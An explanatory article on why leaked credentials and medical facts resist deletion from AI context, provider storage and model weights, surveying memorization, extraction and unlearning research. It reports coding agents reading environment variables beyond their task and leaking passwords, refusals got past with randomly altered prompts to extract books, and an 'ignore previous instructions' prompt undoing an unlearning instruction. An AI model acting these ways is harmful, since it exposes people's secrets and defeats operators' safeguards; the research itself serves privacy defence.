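# Why sensitive information cannot simply be deleted from AI training data or context

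## What does it mean to delete, revoke or replace a piece of information?

Sensitive information is information that harms someone if the wrong party learns it. AI systems take it in when developers train models on large collections of text that happen to contain it, and when users give it to a trained model along with a task. Some of it is credentials, which are data that grant access, such as passwords, API keys, tokens and the private keys behind certificates. The rest is lasting facts, such as a medical diagnosis. An exposure occurs when either kind reaches a place its owner does not fully control.

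Leaked information is hard to remove partly because computers constantly copy data, which is an old problem. A newer problem is that a trained model does not store its training text anywhere an engineer could look for it. Whether these problems matter in a given case depends largely on what kind of information leaked.

### A key and a diagnosis in one paste

Suppose a hospital programmer is debugging the appointment system and copies a few hundred lines of log output into a coding agent. An agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps, often with memory that lasts beyond one session. A coding agent reads and edits files and runs commands. Two of the log lines should not have been included. One contains an access key to the hospital's account with AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, and the other contains a patient's name next to an HIV diagnosis.

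An access key has two parts, an identifier and a secret, and a program needs both to sign its requests, as AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users* explains. Anyone who holds them has the same access as the owner, according to AWS's *Secure access keys*. If the agent is Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, both lines now lie in at least these places:

- The context, which is all the text the model works from on the current task: instructions, files, tool results and earlier messages. The paste is now one of those messages, and the model has to take account of it again at every later turn.
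- The KV cache. To continue a text, a model computes intermediate results (keys and values) for every token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Providers store these results so that the next turn need not start from zero. OpenAI, whose models work the same way, sets a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes for an entry on its recent models, or 12 hours if the developer asks for it, and may keep entries longer.
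- The programmer's own disk. Claude Code writes whatever passes through a tool, pasted text included, to an unencrypted transcript. By default it deletes the transcript after 30 days, Anthropic states in its guide to the program's files.
- The agent's memory. Claude Code writes notes for later use and loads them at the start of every conversation, as Anthropic describes. If one of the notes mentions the key or the patient, the 30-day clean-up skips it.
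- Anthropic's servers. Under its data policy Anthropic keeps sessions for 30 days for business customers, and for consumers who refuse to let it train on their data. For consumers who agree, it keeps them for five years.

The account type also determines whether Anthropic can use the log for training. Anthropic does not train on business customers' sessions unless they opt in. On a consumer account with the training setting switched on, the two lines can become training data for a later model.

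There will also be derived copies, such as a summary, a plan or a later reply, that may still reveal the original. Even the KV cache, which contains numbers and no text, can leak information. OpenAI warns of "cache-hit probing", in which someone submits guesses and checks which ones produce cache hits to learn whether matching text was processed earlier.

### Weights and context

A language model is a long calculation that turns a stretch of text into a probability for each token that might come next. The weights are the numbers inside that calculation, often many billions of them, and they determine the model's behaviour. Training begins with weights that produce nonsense. A program feeds in real text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, and works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have made that token more likely. It then shifts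 the weights a tiny amount in the better direction and repeats this with the next batch of text.

If the hospital's log were in the training text, training on the line about the patient would adjust the model's weights to make that diagnosis more likely after that name. Every other line would adjust the same weights in its own way, and the effects would add together. Sometimes the model can then reproduce a particular line closely, which researchers call memorization, but more often the line has only a faint effect. In both cases, an engineer cannot point to a weight that contains the diagnosis. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a database, where an entry has an address and an administrator can delete it. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) compares data that has gone into a model to food that someone has eaten, though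 people would like to treat it as something a company borrowed and can give back. Developers can instead take the line out of the training set, where it is still ordinary text, and train a new model.

Information in context is different because running a model on the pasted log doesn't change its weights. If the programmer closes the session and opens a new one, the model starts with a fresh context, and its answers won't reflect the log unless a memory note or a reopened transcript brings it back. The log is therefore easy to remove from the model but hard to remove from everything around it, such as saved transcripts and memory notes. When information is in the weights, the main difficulty is removing it from the model itself.

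### Erasing, blocking and replacing

Someone who discovers the paste an hour later can try to erase the copies, block access to them, or make the information useless by replacing it.

Erasing information succeeds only if it reaches every copy. *Memory Undone* (2026) points out that a deletion has to propagate through copies, caches and derived data, in systems that engineers mostly built to accumulate data. In a shared code repository, for example, each collaborator has a clone, a full copy with its history. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* tells users that they cannot clean other people's clones and must ask the owners to do it. A colleague who updates an old clone and uploads it again puts the data back. A colleague who notices that the shared history has changed can also compare it with an old clone and find exactly what somebody wanted to hide. Claude Code, a coding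 agent, has a command that purges a project's transcripts and memory, but the command does not delete saved heap snapshots, which are diagnostic dumps of the program's working memory that contain the full conversation.

Blocking leaves the information in place but restricts access to it. File permissions do this, as do filters that stop a model from printing anything that resembles a patient record. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removing information from a model from suppressing its outputs, and they expect suppression to stay imperfect because nobody can foresee every use of a system. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and adds that suppressed information may remain recoverable. Cryptographic erasure is also a form of blocking, because it destroys the key to encrypted data but leaves the data in place. It is thorough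 enough that it can be treated as erasing, provided nobody kept the key.

Replacing a piece of information leaves existing copies in place. Revocation means declaring a credential invalid before its expiry date, so that systems should refuse it. Rotation means issuing a new credential, moving every user of the old one to it, and then invalidating the old one. Tenable's *2.12 Ensure access keys are rotated every 90 days or less* describes the procedure for an AWS key: creating a second key, updating all applications and tools to use it, confirming that it works, deactivating the first key, and finally deleting it. AWS allows two keys per user, so both can exist during the changeover.

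Once the hospital has done this, the old key may remain in the transcript, the provider's logs and the weights of a future model, but it no longer gives access to anything. GitHub therefore tells users to revoke or rotate an exposed secret before doing anything else. It adds that this may be enough, and that rewriting the repository's history may not be worth the work.

Even for keys, rotation only prevents future misuse. A long-term AWS key remains valid until someone revokes it (temporary ones expire automatically). Anyone who found the hospital's key during that first hour could have used it to download a patient database, and rotating the key afterwards would not recover the copied data.

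The diagnosis cannot be rotated like the AWS key. The key works because AWS's servers check it against a record that AWS can change. The diagnosis does harm because it is true. An employer who reads it can act on it without checking with the hospital, and the hospital cannot issue the patient a different medical history. The hospital could issue a new record number, which would help if the log had identified the patient only by the old number, but the log also contained a name. The only remaining options are to erase the diagnosis or block it, and whether erasing is possible depends largely on what counts as erasure.

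### As if it had never arrived

The strictest answer is that after a deletion the system should be in the state it would have been in had the data never arrived. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, turned this into a precise definition, using tools from cryptography. They imagine three parties: a data collector *X*, a person *Y* who sends *X* some data and later asks for its deletion, and an environment *Z*, which stands for everybody else. They then compare two runs of the world. In the real run, *Y* sends the data and *X* processes the deletion request. In the ideal run, *Y* stays silent throughout. The collector complies if nobody can tell the two runs apart by examining what is left in *X*'s memory together with everything that *Z* has seen:

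$$\left|\Pr[D(\text{state}_X^{\text{real}}, \text{view}_Z^{\text{real}})=1]-\Pr[D(\text{state}_X^{\text{ideal}}, \text{view}_Z^{\text{ideal}})=1]\right|\le \varepsilon$$

Here *D* is any test that outputs 1 or 0, and ε is negligibly small. If some test gave a noticeably different result in the two runs, a trace of the data would remain.

This requires much more than emptying a file. If a server stores files side by side, the gap after a deletion can reveal how large the missing file was, and perhaps whose it was. The collector must also delete anything it derived from the data, which Garg and colleagues themselves read as more than European data-protection law requires. And because the test covers what *Z* has seen, the collector must never have shown the data to anyone. If the coding agent had put the diagnosis into a web search while looking for the bug, no later deletion would let the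 provider pass the test. Garg and colleagues offer a looser version for a collector that passes data on to parties who themselves delete on request, such as a firm that rents its storage from a larger one. Neither version lets a patient verify the deletion, and both assume an honest collector, since a dishonest one could always keep a secret copy.

Machine unlearning applies the same idea to trained models. Call the training data $D$, the part to remove (the forget set) $D_f$, and the training procedure $A$, which involves some randomness. Exact unlearning, as Xu and colleagues formulate it, requires the altered weights to follow the same probability distribution as $A(D \setminus D_f)$, the weights produced by training without the forget set. Good answers to a list of test questions are not enough to show that a model meets this requirement. Retraining from scratch without $D_f$ satisfies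 it but often takes too much computation to be practical for large models, so most unlearning methods try to approximate the result with less. Even perfect retraining removes only the documents in $D_f$. If a patient's diagnosis also appears in a document outside $D_f$, the new model still trains on it.

In *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022) object that the strict standard rules out ordinary services. Suppose Alice posts a message on a public bulletin board, Bob reads it, and Alice deletes it. What Bob has seen differs from what he would have seen if Alice had never posted, so the board fails Garg and colleagues' test, as would any bulletin board that anyone reads. Cohen, Smith and colleagues instead propose deletion-as-control, which lets the collector use Alice's data freely until she asks for its removal. After that, her data may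 not affect what the collector stores or does, except through influence that comes back to it through other people.

The formal test is to rerun the collector without Alice while replaying every message that the others really sent. The collector complies if the rerun can end in the same state using random choices that are distributed almost as they were in the real run. If Bob copied Alice's message and posted it under his own name, his post would be among the replayed messages, and the board could keep it.

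*Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (Godin and Lamontagne, 2022) proposes a still weaker definition, intended to separate deletion from secrecy entirely. Roughly, the collector may keep whatever could be reconstructed from what other parties have already seen. Cohen and colleagues think this is too permissive, because a board that records who has read each post could then keep every post that anyone had opened.

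None of these definitions addresses people who have already read the data, such as a colleague who saw the patient's name on the programmer's screen or an engineer at the provider who opened the log while investigating a fault. Under the strict standard, a disclosure by the provider to an outsider is a violation that later deletion cannot repair. Deletion-as-control exempts what outsiders have learned, and Cohen and colleagues accept that someone could learn the data in full before the deletion and publish it afterwards. The definitions put conditions only on a machine's memory and the messages it sends, so this limit is hardly a flaw in the mathematics. But a confirmation of deletion covers only one organisation's computers, and the patient cannot tell from it who knows the diagnosis.

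A deletion can even reveal information to people who never saw the data. If a hospital publishes a count of its HIV patients, and the count falls from 41 to 40 just after one known person asks for deletion, anyone who saw both figures can infer that the person has HIV. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) show in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that this can happen even with perfect retraining, and that a deletion can also expose people who didn't request it. Suppose five people have the values 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and a service publishes the median, 30. If the person with the value 50 withdraws, the service publishes the lower of the two middle values, 20, which reveals somebody else's value. The researchers also prove that, for some tasks, an attacker who controls only a few records can reconstruct nearly the whole dataset by deleting those records one at a time and looking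 at each new result. Their proposed definition would forbid deletions from leaking anything further about the people who stay in the data. It would not give the same protection to the person who leaves, so anyone who saw both hospital counts could still work out that person's status by subtraction.

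## How does sensitive information get into AI systems, and how much of it can be extracted?

Much of the text in language models' training sets comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. The security company Truffle Security searched for working credentials in the December 2024 edition, which holds 400 terabytes from 2.67 billion pages (Leon, 2025, *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*). Its scanner, TruffleHog, looks for strings in the format of a known credential, then tries each one on the service it belongs to. Only strings that logged in counted as live.

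The scan found 11,908 live secrets on 2.76 million pages, or about one in every thousand pages scanned. Developers had written many of them into the code that a website sends to every visitor's browser. Nearly 1,500 were keys for the mailing service Mailchimp. Almost two thirds of the secrets appeared on more than one page, and one key for the service WalkScore appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains.

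TruffleHog found far more secret-like strings that it could not verify, and a model trains on dead keys just as it trains on live ones. But the title of Leon's article overstates what the scan showed. Truffle Security searched Common Crawl, not DeepSeek's own training set, and AI companies filter Common Crawl before they use it. No one outside the companies knows how many of the 11,908 secrets reached any particular model.

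Personal documents get into image datasets in much the same way. DataComp CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong and colleagues (2025) downloaded its small version, a random selection of 12.8 million samples, in April 2025 and searched it for faces and names. They found passports, driving licences and credit cards, as well as more than 800 résumés and cover letters that they could match to real people through web searches. The download software blurs faces by default, but they estimated that it misses about 102 million faces in the full collection. They used a broader category than the legal definition of personal data because some privacy laws may not cover widely accessible information.

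### What coding agents pick up and publish

Credentials also enter through the context, often through coding agents, which need passwords to do their work. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most commands. If the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves a rule in a settings file inside the project folder. The rule is sometimes a general pattern, but when it is the exact command, any password in that command is saved as plain text. If the developer later publishes the project, the file can be published too.

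In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported 2,539 secrets in 1,994 public GitHub repositories, exposed through this feature and a few related files. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the settings file, and 1,122 of them contained a total of 1,379 different secrets. Apiiro counted a string as a secret if it matched a known key format or was a password or token next to a public server's address, and an AI reviewer had to agree. The other 1,160 secrets were in older versions of the file, a second settings file that teams share on purpose, and saved agent transcripts, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026).

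More than a third of the secrets in the current files give direct access to a database, and one was the owner password for a medical-records database. In half of the affected repositories, the secrets had been visible for at least 217 days. Another 734 secrets remained only in old versions, usually because someone had deleted the file without removing it from the repository's history. Unlike Truffle Security, Apiiro did not test whether the credentials worked, so its total includes both working and non-working ones. One company it notified confirmed that its key was live.

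The file grows with every approval. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one in ten files above 8 kilobytes contained a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those below 500 bytes. Two widely used scanners, one of them TruffleHog, both missed 215 of the 1,122 files because a password typed into a command looks like an ordinary word. The Common Crawl count also relied on TruffleHog, so it probably left out many passwords too.

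Anthropic and Apiiro disagree about who put the files on GitHub. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, concluded that developers must have created and uploaded these copies by hand, because Claude Code configures the version-control program git to ignore the file. Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reproduces his reply. But the ignore instruction applies only on the computer where Claude Code wrote it, and has no effect on a file already in the repository. Apiiro also traced 1,105 repositories and found that in 539 of them, a commit (a saved set of changes) listing Claude as co-author had changed the file, which is hard to reconcile with developers alone being responsible. Cherny said Anthropic was looking into ways to prevent the problem, including basic secret scanning.

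Other files put secrets directly into the context. Coding agents read a project's instruction file at the start of every session, and Radware's *The New .env* reports live keys in these files. The company repeatedly saw a note on how to fix an "API key invalid" error, and the note marked the placeholder key as the mistake. The security company GitGuardian counted 24,008 unique secrets in configuration files for MCP, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data.

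An agent can also find secrets that nobody meant to give it. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review and instead collected all the variables set on the computer, including live passwords. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files and leaked production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. One incident doesn't show how often agents do this. But an agent that reads widely will come across secrets fairly often, since GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of companies' internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones.

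Agents also publish sensitive information in images. Glow's *PixelLeak* reports that agents put more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations on public GitHub pages when developers asked them to attach screenshots to proposed code changes. Some of the images showed credentials or personal data. A scanner that searches text for key formats will not find a password in an image.

### Who reads the prompts

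To find out whether anyone picks up credentials left in prompts, a team at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to common AI services between July and November 2026. Each contained decoys, such as AWS keys, passwords and web addresses, that existed nowhere else. If someone used a decoy, the team knew that the prompt had leaked. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports break-ins at three providers, and prompts that leaked despite a "zero data retention" setting, which is supposed to stop providers from storing them.

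Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Dragos* that none of the three providers had noticed the intruders before Dragos contacted them. At the largest provider, the attacker copied every request during some periods in late October, including those it rejected before any model ran. The attackers made tens of thousands of calls with the AWS keys, listing storage, searching for more secrets and creating their own user accounts.

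Information also leaked without a break-in. On marketplaces that send each request to the cheapest seller of computing, some sellers offered low prices, switched on logging and read the requests they received. People on home internet connections then tried the passwords in them by hand. One Chinese AI lab's system opened the decoy addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of the requests that carried a no-collection or zero-retention setting.

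Dragos did not name the companies, and much of the leakage involved resellers and routers, which pass requests on to whichever provider is available. A customer who deals directly with one large provider therefore cannot use these results to estimate how likely a leak is. One large American provider also opened a decoy address more than two months after receiving it in a single request.

In one of the incidents that providers have since confirmed, a coding agent working on a public GitHub repository for the provider Together AI published a token for a private repository. Someone used the token to download stored samples of customers' prompts, then searched them for more credentials.

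### How a model memorizes a string

Nobody in these cases had to extract anything from a model's weights. Such extraction is a separate problem, and it matters because developers collect public web pages and repositories for the next training set.

If the training text includes the line "the pharmacy door code is 4821", training on it makes each digit slightly more likely in its place, as with the diagnosis in the hospital's log. Millions of other sentences reinforce most of what a model learns, such as grammar, by shifting the weights in compatible directions. But nothing else in the training text helps to predict 4821, so the model can only get better at this line by storing something specific to it. Later training text partly overwrites what the model stores from a single pass.

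If a line appears repeatedly in the training data, the small adjustments it makes to the model add up. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks*, found that models generate a sequence that occurs ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often, on average, as one that occurs once. Developers remove duplicate documents partly for this reason, but that may not help with something like the WalkScore key, since the pages containing it can differ.

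Larger models also reproduce more of their training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) tested a family of models trained on the same data by giving each one the beginning of a training passage and checking whether it continued word for word. On a sample with many repeated passages, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share reproduced by 19 percentage points. The usual explanation is that a larger model can fit an unusual string with less damage to everything else it has learned. Longer prompts also helped. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of the original and 65% when given 450. An attacker who already has most of a leaked file therefore has a better chance of recovering the rest.

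A model can memorize only a limited amount of its training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which cannot be compressed or guessed, and estimated that a model can store about 3.6 bits per weight. That is 3.6 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights. Such a model may train on 15 trillion tokens, or tens of terabytes of text, so it can keep at most a tiny fraction word for word. That fraction could still include any given secret key. A 40-character AWS secret key contains at most 240 bits, the capacity of fewer than 70 weights.

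### The exposure metric

The first widely used measure of this risk comes from *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2019). The researchers planted made-up secrets in training data, trained a model, and asked how much the model would help someone who was trying to guess them. Let $R$ be the set of all candidates in the right format, and rank them by the probability that the model gives each one. The exposure of the true secret $s$ is

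$$\text{exposure}(s)=\log_2|R|-\log_2\text{rank}(s)$$

The pharmacy's door code has 10,000 possible values, and $\log_2 10{,}000\approx 13.3$. If the model ranks 4821 first, the exposure is 13.3 bits, the maximum, and an attacker who follows the model's ranking gets in on the first try. If 4821 ranks 100th, the exposure is $13.3-6.6=6.7$ bits, and the attacker needs 100 tries. A model that had never seen the code would rank it at random, and at rank 5,000, halfway down the list, the exposure is 1 bit. Each additional bit of exposure halves the number of guesses the attacker needs.

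The models of 2019 were tiny by present standards, but they already memorized planted secrets early in training, well before engineers would consider them overtrained. Carlini, Liu and colleagues recovered real credit card and Social Security numbers from a model trained on emails from the energy company Enron.

The metric is more useful to developers than to attackers, because calculating the rank requires knowing the secret. It also assumes that the attacker knows the format and can go through the candidates. A four-digit door code can have maximum exposure even if the model rarely prints it unprompted, because the code only has to be more likely than the 9,999 other codes, not every other way of continuing the sentence.

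### Extraction from real models

Later experiments looked for text that models had memorized without researchers planting it. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) generated 600,000 texts with OpenAI's GPT-2, selected 1,800 that looked memorized and confirmed that 604 contained memorized training text, including people's names and contact details. Some of the memorized strings occurred in only one training document. In the listed examples of random-looking strings, that document repeated the string at least ten times, although the finding has often been cited as proof that a single appearance is enough.

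Two more recent studies used novels, because anyone can check a model's output against the original. With an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, researchers can calculate the probability of a passage without having to generate it. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, took 50 tokens from a book as the prompt and calculated the exact probability that the model would produce the next 50, repeating this throughout the book. For 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce the next passage at least half the time. Even the largest models would reproduce far less of most books.

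Production models are harder to test, since outsiders cannot see the weights and the companies train the models to refuse requests to reproduce training text. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four of them the opening of a book and asked for a continuation. If a model refused, they submitted many randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. Then they repeatedly asked the model to continue. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied without altered requests and produced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% after altered requests got past its refusals. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took far more attempts and stopped after 4%. Newer models have since replaced all four, but the experiment shows that a model that refuses to reproduce a book may still contain a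 nearly complete copy of it.

A famous novel is close to a best case for extraction because the web is full of copies and quotations of it. For credentials, the most direct evidence is somewhat older. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, took code files from GitHub that contained credentials, removed the credentials, and asked two code-completion tools to fill in the gaps. With 900 prompts, they got 2,702 plausible credentials from GitHub Copilot and 129 from Amazon's CodeWhisperer. At least 3.6% of Copilot's and 5.4% of CodeWhisperer's were real strings from GitHub, and two still worked. Most of the rest were invented strings in the right format, but an attacker can still find the working credentials by trying every string, as Truffle Security's scanner did.

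### Why the owner cannot rule it out

These experiments suggest that known methods usually cannot extract a key that appeared once, in one file, but they do not show that the key is gone. Every extraction rate depends on the prompts and the number of attempts. If a model produces a key once in a thousand tries, an owner who tries ten times has a 99% chance of not seeing it, while an attacker who tries 3,000 times has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A better prompt may raise the odds further, and an attacker with open weights can spend years looking for one because nobody can recall the weights.

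The owner of a leaked key also lacks most of the information needed to estimate the risk. Companies seldom publish their training sets, so the owner cannot tell whether the key was in one, or how many times. Calculating the key's exposure requires the probabilities that the model assigns to it, and many providers do not offer these for text that a customer supplies. The owner could ask the model about the key, but that would mean sending at least part of it to someone else's servers.

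## Can a trained model be made to forget?

Researchers treat retraining a model from scratch without the deleted text as the reference standard for machine unlearning, because nothing in the new weights comes from that text. They also use retrained models as controls. If an attack extracts an answer from one of these models, the answer was a guess or came from another document.

Retraining is expensive because the model has to process all the remaining data again. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, so a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 7 × 10²³ operations. Leaving out two lines of a log saves practically none of them, and a company that gets deletion requests every week would never stop retraining. Training a model in separate parts, so that only one part has to be redone, lowers the cost. The developer also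 has to know which documents to leave out, but Xu and colleagues point out that people may ask for the removal of a fact that the model learned from documents nobody can identify.

Approximate methods instead adjust the existing model's weights in a short extra round of training, called fine-tuning, which uses a tiny fraction of the computing power needed for the original training.

### Running training backwards

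Training lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text. For each token the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Unlearning tries to raise the loss on the forget set while keeping the model's behaviour on the retain set as it was. In the general form that Xu and colleagues give, a program looks for weights $\theta$ that make this sum small:

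$$J(\theta)=\lambda_f L_f(\theta)+\lambda_r L_r(\theta)$$

$L_r$ is the ordinary loss on the retain set. $L_f$ falls as the model gets worse at reproducing the forget set, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance between the two losses. The retain set is usually a small sample of the remaining data, since training on all of it would take as much computation as starting over.

The simplest choice for $L_f$ is the ordinary loss on the forget set with a minus sign in front, which gives a method called gradient ascent. If the forget set contains "the pharmacy door code is 4821", each step makes 4821 a little less likely after "the pharmacy door code is", the opposite of what training did. That loss, $-\log p$, has no upper limit, so gradient ascent keeps lowering $p$ from one in a thousand to one in a million and beyond, changing weights that the model also uses for everything else.

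Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, report results for Meta's Llama 3 on TOFU, a widely used test in which a model learns facts about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. Gradient ascent alone cut the model's score for general usefulness from 0.62 to zero. Gradient difference, a variant that adds a retain term, kept the score at 0.59, but the model's answers about the removed authors were still easy to tell apart from those of a model that had never learned about them.

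Negative preference optimization slows down as it succeeds. Let $p_\theta$ be the probability that the current model gives to an unwanted answer, $p_0$ the probability that the original model gave it, and $\gamma$ a positive setting:

$$L_f=\frac{2}{\gamma}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta}{p_0}\right)^{\gamma}\right)$$

Gradient ascent pushes $\log p_\theta$ down with a constant weight of 1. The formula above uses a weight of $2r^\gamma/(1+r^\gamma)$, where $r=p_\theta/p_0$. This weight also starts at 1, but with $\gamma=1$ it falls to about 0.02 by the time the answer is a hundred times less likely than it was at the start, so the method does much less damage to the rest of the model.

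Other methods edit the model's internal representations. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, its activations. Representation misdirection, or RMU, picks certain layers and trains the model to produce meaningless activations there whenever it reads text from the forget set. If $h_\theta(x)$ are the activations for a text $x$, $h_0(x)$ those of the original model, and $u$ a fixed random vector, the quantity to minimize is roughly

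$$\lVert h_\theta(x_f)-u\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert h_\theta(x_r)-h_0(x_r)\rVert^2$$

for texts $x_f$ from the forget set and $x_r$ from the retain set. The later layers then have only noise to work with when someone asks about the removed material.

### Filters and hidden instructions

A developer can quickly suppress unwanted answers without changing the model's weights. One way is to begin every conversation with an instruction not to discuss a particular patient, and another is to filter the model's replies. The developer can also train a small second model only on the data to be forgotten (the forget set) and subtract a multiple of its token scores from the main model's, which makes the unwanted answers less likely.

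Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, set aside methods that rely on an instruction or a filter because they are too easy to defeat. Anyone who has the weights can run the original model without either one. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need the weights. *DUET* (2026) describes a test with 500 questions about Harry Potter, in which a hidden instruction lowered a model's score from about 40 to 4.5. A single prompt telling the model to ignore previous instructions raised the score to 37.6.

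Instructions also work less well as the list of forbidden facts grows. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested two prompt-based methods on TOFU and scored how closely the model behaved like one that had never seen the authors to be forgotten, with 1 as the best score. The better method scored 0.405 for two authors and 0.006 for twenty.

Still, a provider that keeps its weights private can add a filter the same day, and customers cannot switch it off. This makes the filter a useful stopgap while the developer works on a more thorough fix.

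### Four hundred invented people

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it could in principle remove the information. Hu and colleagues tested whether it does so for sensitive personal data. They invented 400 people by combining 20 first names with 20 last names, and gave each person a birth year between 1975 and 2005, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They wrote four differently worded questions about every fact, 6,400 in all, and fine-tuned two open-weight models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, to memorize the answers.

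Then they tried to remove one kind of fact at a time, for 20 people with birth years and blood types and for five people with postcodes and insurance numbers. They compared five methods: gradient ascent, gradient difference, negative preference optimization, gradient ascent with a retain term that keeps the model's token probabilities close to their original values, and preference optimization, which trains the model to reply "I don't know" or something similar.

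The three versions of gradient ascent did well on the usual test. When asked for a postcode after the third version, DeepSeek-7B produced strings such as 7766667888 and got a perfect score for forgetting.

The researchers then changed only how they read the model's output. They gave it the question along with the start of the answer, "Taylor Zimmerman's address postcode is". At each position they considered only the characters that a Canadian postcode allows there (letters in the first, third and fifth places, digits in the others), and took the one that the model rated least likely:

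$$v_t=\arg\min_{v\in V_t}P_\theta(v\mid q,v_1,\dots,v_{t-1})$$

Here $V_t$ is the set of allowed characters at position $t$, and $q$ is the question followed by the start of the answer. For Taylor Zimmerman, this gave the correct postcode, N5J2E7. Over the whole test, it recovered up to 97% of postcodes.

The table below shows why, using made-up numbers for the second character of that postcode. It covers only the ten digits because the attacker ignores everything else.

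| Next digit after "N" | Original model | After gradient ascent | Retrained without the postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | 99.1% | 0.000001% | 10% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 60% | 10% |
| Each of the other eight | 0.1% | 5% | 10% |

After gradient ascent, the most likely digit is 8, but the postcode's real digit, 5, can still be identified because the model rates it far below the others. Ordinary training text would not have produced such a low rating for 5 in this one place. The unlearning program created the gap by pushing on that digit, so the gap identifies it as reliably as the 99.1% did before. In the retrained model, all ten digits are about equally likely, so neither the highest-ranked nor the lowest-ranked digit reveals the real one.

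The exposure metric from *The Secret Sharer* has the same flaw. If unlearning moves the pharmacy's door code to last place among the 10,000 candidates, its exposure is $\log_2 10{,}000-\log_2 10{,}000=0$ bits, the best possible score, but an attacker who starts from the bottom of the list would guess the code on the first try.

Hu and colleagues ran the same procedure on a model that they had fine-tuned without the facts in question. Its score for postcodes and insurance numbers did not change, so the procedure does not produce correct answers that the model never learned. They also tracked gradient difference step by step. As it ran longer, the facts appeared less in the model's ordinary answers, but the researchers could read off more of them from the bottom.

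Preference optimization had taught the model to begin with a refusal. But when the researchers supplied the start of the answer and allowed only characters of the right type, the characters the model ranked most likely were usually correct. The measured rate of forgetting for birth years fell from 82% to 3%.

Negative preference optimization best resisted attempts to recover the removed information. Neither the top nor the bottom of the model's ranking of possible answers revealed much, probably because the method stops lowering the correct answer before it reaches the bottom. But the method had also removed less to begin with. Its score for forgetting birth years was only 55%, and in one example the model answered 1981 for someone born in 1980. When the researchers collected many likely postcodes instead of one, the best was closer to the correct postcode than the best of the same number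 of random guesses, so some trace of the information remained.

The 97% is the share of characters that were correct, in a test that covered only five people's postcodes. The models had also seen every fact in four versions over 30 rounds of training, far more exposure than a line in a log would usually get. And the attack needs the model's probabilities for all the allowed characters, which an owner of the weights has but a customer of a closed model often does not. The experiment is good evidence that these methods can hide a private fact without removing it, but weak evidence about how often this happens in practice.

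Stronger settings did not solve the problem either. Hu and colleagues could recover nothing at some learning rates, but at those rates the model had often lost much of its ability to answer other questions, and sometimes nearly all of it.

### Other ways to get the answer back

An attacker with the weights can also try to recover unlearned information by training the model further. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took facts that Llama 3 had learned in its original training, such as the years of 20th-century events, and applied unlearning to five groups of 157 facts. They then retrained the model on four of the groups and tested it on the fifth. The facts in the four groups don't help anyone work out those in the fifth, so a large improvement on the fifth had to come from information still in the weights. For each of three unlearning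 methods, the retrained model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Unlearning had probably taught the model to answer all such questions wrongly, and retraining on some of them reversed this for the rest.

The attacker in that experiment already had most of the forget set. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that harmless data can be enough to restore removed information. The researchers removed ten TOFU authors from a model, then fine-tuned it either on other facts about the same authors or on questions about the full names of different authors. The questions about names brought the removed names back much more readily. In one setting, they did so within a few steps, while the other facts about the removed authors never did. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the form of the sentences matters more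 than their topic. In a test with Harry Potter material, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as descriptions of the characters.

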